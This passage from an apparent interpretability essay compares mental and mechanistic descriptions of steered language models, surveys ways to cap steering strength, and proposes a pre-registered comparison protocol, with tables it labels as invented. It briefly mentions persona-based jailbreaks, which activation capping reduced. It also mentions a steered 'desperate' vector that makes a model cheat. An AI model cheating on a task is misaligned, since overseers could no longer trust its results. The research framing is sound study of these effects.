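The parity argument removes an objection to describing language models in mental terms, but it doesn't provide a reason to do so. A pocket calculator also gives nonsense if a high voltage is applied to its circuits. This doesn't show that the calculator lacks beliefs, but we had no reason to think it had any.

We predict each other's actions from beliefs and desires all the time, in widely varying situations, and people can tell us what they think. We also know from our own case that at least one human brain has a mind. For these reasons, a seizure doesn't make us doubt that people have minds. The evidence for monkeys is weaker, but it includes flexible behaviour outside the experiment and brains much like ours. For a language model, the evidence has to come from its behaviour with gentle steering or none, and hearing about seizures won't make that evidence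 more convincing to people who find it weak.

The argument applies only where people would fail in a comparable way. If a slight push to a model's supposed belief about umbrellas left its advice about rain unchanged but altered its answers about chess, a defender couldn't reply that brains fail in the same way, because weak stimulation of MT had nothing like this effect on the monkeys.

We also can't use the argument to find the strength at which a mental description of a model should stop working. In MT, the change occurs somewhere between 10 and 80 µA, plausibly because of the size of the groups of neurons that share a preferred direction. Microamps don't convert into values of α, and a language model has no known equivalent of those groups that would set the limit. Even within the brain, the strength of the current isn't a reliable guide. Cicmil and Krug report that monkeys can detect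 strong stimulation of the primary visual cortex with little training, but need thousands of trials to detect stimulation of higher visual areas reliably.

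## How strong may interventions be in a fair comparison?

The choice of steering strengths can decide which kind of description wins. Suppose researchers steer a model at four rising strengths and sort its replies into four types: unaffected by the steering, affected but still on topic, fluent but off topic, and broken. Two teams try to predict the type of each reply, one using a mental description of the model and the other a mechanistic one. These scores are invented:

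| Steering strength | Mental description | Mechanistic description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 85% | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% |
| 4 (strongest) | 10% | 60% |

The mental description scores higher than the mechanistic description over the two weakest strengths (82.5% to 71%) and over the three weakest (75% to 69%), but lower over all four (58.75% to 66.75%). The result therefore depends on whether researchers include strength 4 and how often they test it. If they divide the other tests equally among the three weaker strengths, the mechanistic description scores higher once strength 4 makes up more than about 11% of all tests.

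Including every strength would also bias the comparison. α has no upper bound, and the limit law gets more accurate as α grows, so researchers could make the mechanistic description win by adding extreme tests. A comparison therefore needs a maximum strength, or at least a stated mix of strengths. Most existing methods for limiting strength were designed to steer a model without ruining its text, and they need some adapting before they can serve as rules for a comparison.

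### Percentiles of natural values

An obvious limit is a feature's natural range. Researchers run the model on a large sample of text, record the feature's value on every token, and never raise the feature above, say, the 99th percentile of those values.

Features from a sparse autoencoder are usually at zero. If the bridge feature is active on one token in a thousand, its 99th percentile is 0, and the rule forbids turning it up at all. Taking the percentile over only the tokens where the feature is active fixes this, but interventions within the limit may still be too weak to have much visible effect. Anthropic's researchers usually had to go outside the observed range to get interesting results from Claude 3 Sonnet. Setting a separate range for each feature also allows unnatural combinations, such as a strongly active bridge feature in a lentil recipe.

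*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a percentile as a floor. The axis is a direction in activation space. It runs from the model's average activation when it plays other characters, such as a hermit or a ghost, to its average activation when it answers as an ordinary AI assistant. Activations near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies, so the method, called activation capping, raises any activation that falls too low:

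h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the floor. If τ is 5, an activation at 3 moves up to 5, and one at 7 does not change.

To set τ, the researchers measured the positions of 912,000 samples in which the model answered questions as itself or in character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these positions and kept the 25th because it best balanced reducing harmful replies with preserving benchmark scores. Applying this floor to eight layers of Qwen 3 32B or sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting benchmark performance.

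That is a sensible way to tune a safety measure, but in a comparison of descriptions it would make the limit depend on the results. The 25th percentile can also be justified without the results, because the assistant's average reply falls close to it. A comparison could set its limit using only that kind of reason.

A percentile also depends on the text in the sample. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The model's average default activation was above the English floor in English but below it in the other 30 languages, so a rule that leaves normal English replies alone would change normal replies in Spanish. The gap was larger for languages with less text on the web. The direction of the axis also varied, with a cosine of 0.911 between the Spanish and English axes but only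 0.378 between Swahili and English. Two separate extractions in Swahili agreed at 0.886, so noise explains little of that difference.

The same thing could happen within one language. If researchers take their percentiles from web pages and run the comparison on programming questions, some unsteered activations may already be out of range. They can check this with little compute by first applying the limit to the unsteered model on the test prompts.

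### Steering to a target value

Adding a fixed αv moves every token equally, including tokens that already show the intended behaviour. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instead move activations to a chosen value, and only when they need moving. They trained a classifier to separate, for example, honest replies from dishonest ones. A token whose activation is on the dishonest side of the boundary moves to

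target = μ + ασ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest replies along the steering direction. Tokens on the honest side don't change.

Suppose the honest replies have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary is at 4. With α = 1, the target is 7.

| Token's starting value | After steering to the target | After adding 5 to every token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
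| 3.9 | 7 | 8.9 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 |

Adding 5 suits the first token but pushes the last one five standard deviations above the honest mean. In multi-turn conversations with Llama-3.3-70B, steering at a fixed strength produced a lot of repetition, and steering to a target produced substantially less.

This method gives α a clear meaning, since α = 2 is always two standard deviations above a natural mean. That makes α a good scale for a comparison, but it doesn't determine how strong an intervention may be. Herbster and colleagues chose their settings based on the output, picking those with the highest trait score among the ones that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a normally prompted model. The tokens that the method moves are also unnatural in that they all end up at exactly the same value, whereas honest replies vary around their mean.

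### Adapting the strength to the prompt

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that the strength α at which a word's probability peaks differs between prompts, and they take this as a reason to choose α separately for each prompt. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this in *In-Distribution Steering*, using a limit computed from activations. They collect prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour and record the activation at each prompt's last token. They then measure each activation's distance from the centre of the group, scaled by the group's spread in each direction. The limit is the 95th percentile of these distances, and each new activation gets the largest α that keeps it within that limit.

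In a two-dimensional example, a group is centred on (4, 0), with a spread of 1 in every direction and a limit of 2. The steering vector is (1, 0).

| Starting activation | Chosen α | Final distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.7 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 5.7 | 2 |
| (0, 3) | 4 | 3 |

The first two activations need very different steering strengths to reach the edge of the same region. The third can't enter the region because it starts too high and steering only moves it sideways. In such cases the method still steers, using the α that brings the activation closest to the centre, so activations can end up outside the distribution.

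The method also checks only part of each activation. Distances become unreliable with thousands of dimensions and few examples, so Vogels and colleagues keep only the main directions of variation, which account for 40% of the total. A steered activation can pass the test and still be far out of range in the directions left out. They found that keeping 30–42% of the variation gave the best steering, but steering well is a different aim from describing the natural range accurately. In open-ended writing by six models, the method ranked first of four for producing the intended behaviour and third for perplexity. The two methods with better perplexity added the same vector everywhere and changed behaviour less.

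*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the steering strength for each token. A small classifier estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the token resembles unwanted text, such as toxic writing. A token that scores 0 stays the same, one that scores 1 gets the full push, and one in between gets a mixture. The score determines where steering happens, but the experimenter can still make the full push as large as they like.

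Adaptive methods make it harder to say what the intervention was when comparing descriptions. "Steer towards honesty, in distribution" could mean α = 2.7 on one prompt and 5.7 on the next. Both teams would need to know either the strength used on each prompt, or the rule that sets it and the data that rule uses.

### Patching in activations from real prompts

The surest way to get a natural activation is to take one from a run on a real prompt. Activation patching does this with an interchange intervention, such as copying an activation from a run on a passage about San Francisco into a run on a lentil recipe. Causal scrubbing, a related method that Liu and Chen mention, also takes replacement activations from other inputs to keep the test close to the natural distribution.

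Patching requires no percentile, and it can be described fairly clearly in mental terms as putting part of the model in the state it would be in after reading about San Francisco. But if researchers replace only part of an activation, the combination may be one that no prompt produces, as Grant and colleagues showed with points in a disc. Even when they replace all of it, the activations at the neighbouring tokens still come from the recipe. Liu and Chen cite a finding that estimates from patching include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement.

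Patching also has no adjustable strength. It can't show what happens at ten times a feature's maximum, so it suits comparisons of mild interventions. If a description fails on whole activations from ordinary prompts, the size of the intervention can't explain the failure.

### A learned model of natural activations

A percentile treats each feature separately, and *In-Distribution Steering* describes natural activations as a simple oval cloud. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* makes fewer assumptions about their shape. It trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on a billion activations from ordinary web text. The diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to these activations. To correct a steered activation, the researchers mix it half-and-half with noise, and the diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps. The result should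 be close to a natural activation and keep most of the steered concept.

In tests on Llama models, steering this way produced more fluent text at the same concept strength. The activations aren't perfectly natural, though. On a measure of the difference between two sets of activations, the diffusion model's own samples for an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 5.93 against real ones, compared with 2.60 for two sets of real activations and 6.91 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder.

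Correcting activations complicates a comparison because the experimenter no longer knows exactly what the intervention was. For example, the diffusion model might remove half of the bridge direction and add something else. A team that knows only "bridge, strength 4" would then be predicting the effect of the wrong change.

It may be better to limit interventions using the diffusion model's error. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a high error on an activation could flag it as unusual. One could then allow only interventions whose activations have errors at or below the 99th percentile for natural activations. This could catch odd combinations of features within an activation, but not across tokens, since the model treats each token separately. It also wouldn't show which mechanism produced the reply, for the same reason that distances at the point of intervention failed in Liu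 and Chen's tests.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to natural activations and compares steering along it with steering in a straight line between two averages. However, steering along the surface changes only the 64 main directions of variation and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaces the whole activation. If steering along the surface gives better results, the reason may be that it keeps part of the original activation rather than that it follows a curve.

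### A cap on lost coherence

Other researchers set the limit by looking at what the model writes. For instance, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* considers only strengths at which fluency and adherence to the prompt both exceed 85% when it reports a method's best result on emotions and personality traits. Any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers repeated the analysis with other cut-offs and found that their method still performed best. The invented scores above would fail this check, because the winner changes with the limit.

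Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing the intervention strength α in two steps. The first is to find α*, the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates, meaning that a few tokens get nearly all the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. The second is to search between 0 and α* for the strength that makes the concept most evident while keeping the increase in cross-entropy below a fixed limit.

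By their approximation for small α, with V as the average variance of M, a budget of B allows

α ≤ √(2B / V)

With V = 0.5, a budget of 0.25 allows α = 1. For larger strengths, researchers have to measure the increase directly.

The first step is useful for finding where the limit law begins to apply. But using α* as the maximum strength when comparing descriptions would exclude the strengths at which the law's predictions are most accurate.

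### A joint score for concept and coherence

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) combines an intervention's effect and any loss in the reply's quality in one score. A judge model gives each steered reply three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction, and is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, or 0 if any rating is 0.

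| Reply | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the steering | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Answers and briefly mentions the concept | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Repeats the concept's name | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The benchmark tries several steering strengths, each a multiple of the feature's maximum activation. It picks the one with the best joint score on half of the instructions and reports its score on the other half, so that a strength that did well by chance doesn't inflate the result. The joint score is not an ordinary mean, because that would give a fairly good score to a model that ignored the steering.

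This is a good way to compare steering methods, but it gives each method the strength that suits it. The chosen strength also depends on how well researchers picked the feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly rebuts AxBench's poor results for sparse autoencoders. It finds that sparse autoencoders can match LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model with few extra weights, when researchers select and label the features carefully. A low joint score may therefore be due to a mislabeled feature rather than a push that was too strong or too weak.

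### Keeping only coherent replies favours the mental description

Limiting interventions to those that leave the output coherent has a more serious flaw in this setting. A description in terms of beliefs and desires predicts that the model will write connected, relevant text, so a rule that keeps only such text selects the cases where the description is most likely to be right. The comparison can then overstate how accurate the description is.

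Consider the invented scores at strength 3, and suppose that 60 of 100 replies are coherent.

| | Right on 60 coherent replies | Right on 40 incoherent replies | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental description | 57 | 3 | 60% |
| Mechanistic description | 39 | 26 | 65% |

The mechanistic description does slightly better across all replies. If researchers discard the incoherent replies as failed runs, the mental description does better, by 95% to 65%. Requiring a minimum average coherence has a similar but milder effect, because it excludes all replies at strengths where incoherent ones are common.

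It is better to treat coherence as one of the things to predict than to limit the mental description to coherent text. With that limit, we could use the description only to predict what kind of reply the model will write if the reply is coherent. Nobody knows before the model writes whether it will be, so the description can't predict much unless it comes with some way of telling.

### Limits in terms of features may favour the mechanistic description

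Setting limits from activations avoids that problem but can introduce the opposite one. If the rule is "no feature may exceed its maximum", every permitted intervention is a change that the feature dictionary can express. The mechanistic team has studied those features one at a time and knows which words each tends to promote. A belief may correspond to no single feature, or to dozens of them, so the changes that mental descriptions handle best might never be tested.

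The choice of directions matters more here than the choice of strengths. Feature labels and most of the evidence for mental descriptions both come from values in the natural range, so staying inside that range doesn't favor either side much. To reduce bias from the choice of directions, researchers could use a mix of dictionary features, differences of means for traits or emotions, and patches from prompts that give the model a new piece of evidence, such as a changed weather forecast. They could then base the limit on a measure of the whole activation, such as its distance from natural activations or the angle through which steering turns it, which doesn't require a list of features. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that activations at a given layer have much the same length whatever the input, which makes angle a fairly natural unit.

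### Excluding failures can make a description irrefutable

If researchers choose the limit on intervention strength after seeing the results, they can exclude every strength at which a description fails, so no result can count against it. Bigelow and colleagues chose the limit for the belief formula this way, which was reasonable for exploring the idea. Mechanistic descriptions have the same problem if a defender can always call a feature's value too unusual for its label to apply.

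The best remedy is to set limits on intervention strength before anyone steers the model, using activations rather than outputs. The researchers would specify the layer, the sample of text, the measure of distance and the cut-off. These choices are never entirely neutral, so it would be wise to specify two or three cut-offs and report the result under each.

A common limit still wouldn't suit every description equally well, and it doesn't need to. Hooke's law is useful even though it fails once a spring's metal deforms. But whoever proposes a description ought to say where it will fail, and the scoring should reward them for getting this right. One way is to have each team forecast its own accuracy at every strength. Suppose the mental team forecasts 85%, 80%, 60% and 25%, and its true scores are 85%, 80%, 60% and 10%. Its forecasts are off by 3.75 points on average. If it had forecast 85%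 throughout, they would be off by 26.25 points. The smaller error shows that the team knew roughly where its description would fail, and didn't just have one that happened to work at low strengths.

The mechanistic team should have to do the same. If it uses a circuit at low strengths and the limit law at high ones, it must say in advance at what strength it will switch.

### A protocol

Both teams should face the same interventions on the same prompts, including some prompts unlike those used to build the steering vectors. Goyal and Daumé found that steered models looked safe until someone tried a jailbreak, and a description that fails to predict such effects should lose points. Each team should give a probability for every type of reply before seeing any steered output. Comparing both teams with a simple baseline that always predicts the unsteered model's most common type of reply would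 show whether either description improves predictions.

Giving both teams the same information is difficult. The limit law requires the steering vector and the output matrix, and it's unclear how a team working in terms of beliefs could use either. If neither team gets them, the mechanistic team loses its best tool. Running the comparison in two rounds would help. In the first, both teams would get only the concept's label, the layer, the strength in natural units and some unsteered replies. In the second, both would also get the vector and the output matrix, plus a fixed amount of computation far below what running the model requires. Without that cap, the mechanistic team could simply reproduce the low-level description.

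The protocol also needs a control that uses random vectors of the same length as the real ones. Yoo and colleagues included one when they compared steering along a language's own axis with steering along the English one. If a random vector makes the model cheat as often as the "desperate" vector does, describing the vector as "desperate" doesn't help explain the cheating. Vectors of equal length don't necessarily disturb the model equally, so a second control could use the difference between activations from two unrelated prompts, rescaled to the same length. Both teams should also have to predict the effects of these controls.

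After each successful prediction, Liu and Chen's downstream check can test, though imperfectly, whether the model produced the reply in its normal way. The check works on choices between two answers, so some of the test questions should have that form. Researchers should report its results next to the scores and keep the cases that fail the check, because dropping them would be another way to exclude failures. A team that predicts a reply produced by a route the model does not normally use still deserves credit for the prediction, but not for explaining how the model normally works.

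Teams should also be allowed to abstain for partial credit. With four types of reply, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so an abstention could earn 0.25 points and a correct answer one point. In the invented example, abstaining at strength 4 would raise the mental team's average from 58.75 to 62.5, still below the mechanistic team's 66.75. The mental team would win if an abstention earned more than 0.42 points, so researchers have to set this value beforehand too.

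The researchers should publish the accuracy of both descriptions at every intervention strength, along with how often each team abstained. Readers can then look at the results for weak interventions if they care about ordinary use, or for strong ones if they want to understand broken states. An average is still useful as a headline result if the researchers published the mix of strengths before the test.

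### Has anyone run such a comparison?

None of the experiments described so far tested how well a mental and a mechanistic description each predict the effects of the same interventions, although such a study may exist. Anthropic's work on emotion vectors comes fairly close, but nobody asked one team to predict a vector's effects from its label and another to predict them from the words the vector makes more likely.

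Bigelow and colleagues' persona tests would make an easy pilot. The belief formula would serve as the mental description. The mechanistic description could combine the simplified model from *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* with the limit law, but the point where one replaces the other would have to be fixed in advance. The mechanistic description would also need an account of how examples in the prompt affect the answer, which neither part provides.

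With no examples in the prompt, the two entries would be hard to tell apart at low strengths, where both predict that the log odds change linearly with strength. At very high strengths, the belief formula predicts near certainty, while the limit law predicts 50%. The published results already fit the limit law better at those strengths, so a fair test would need new personas, and the teams would have to commit to their predictions before anyone steered the model.
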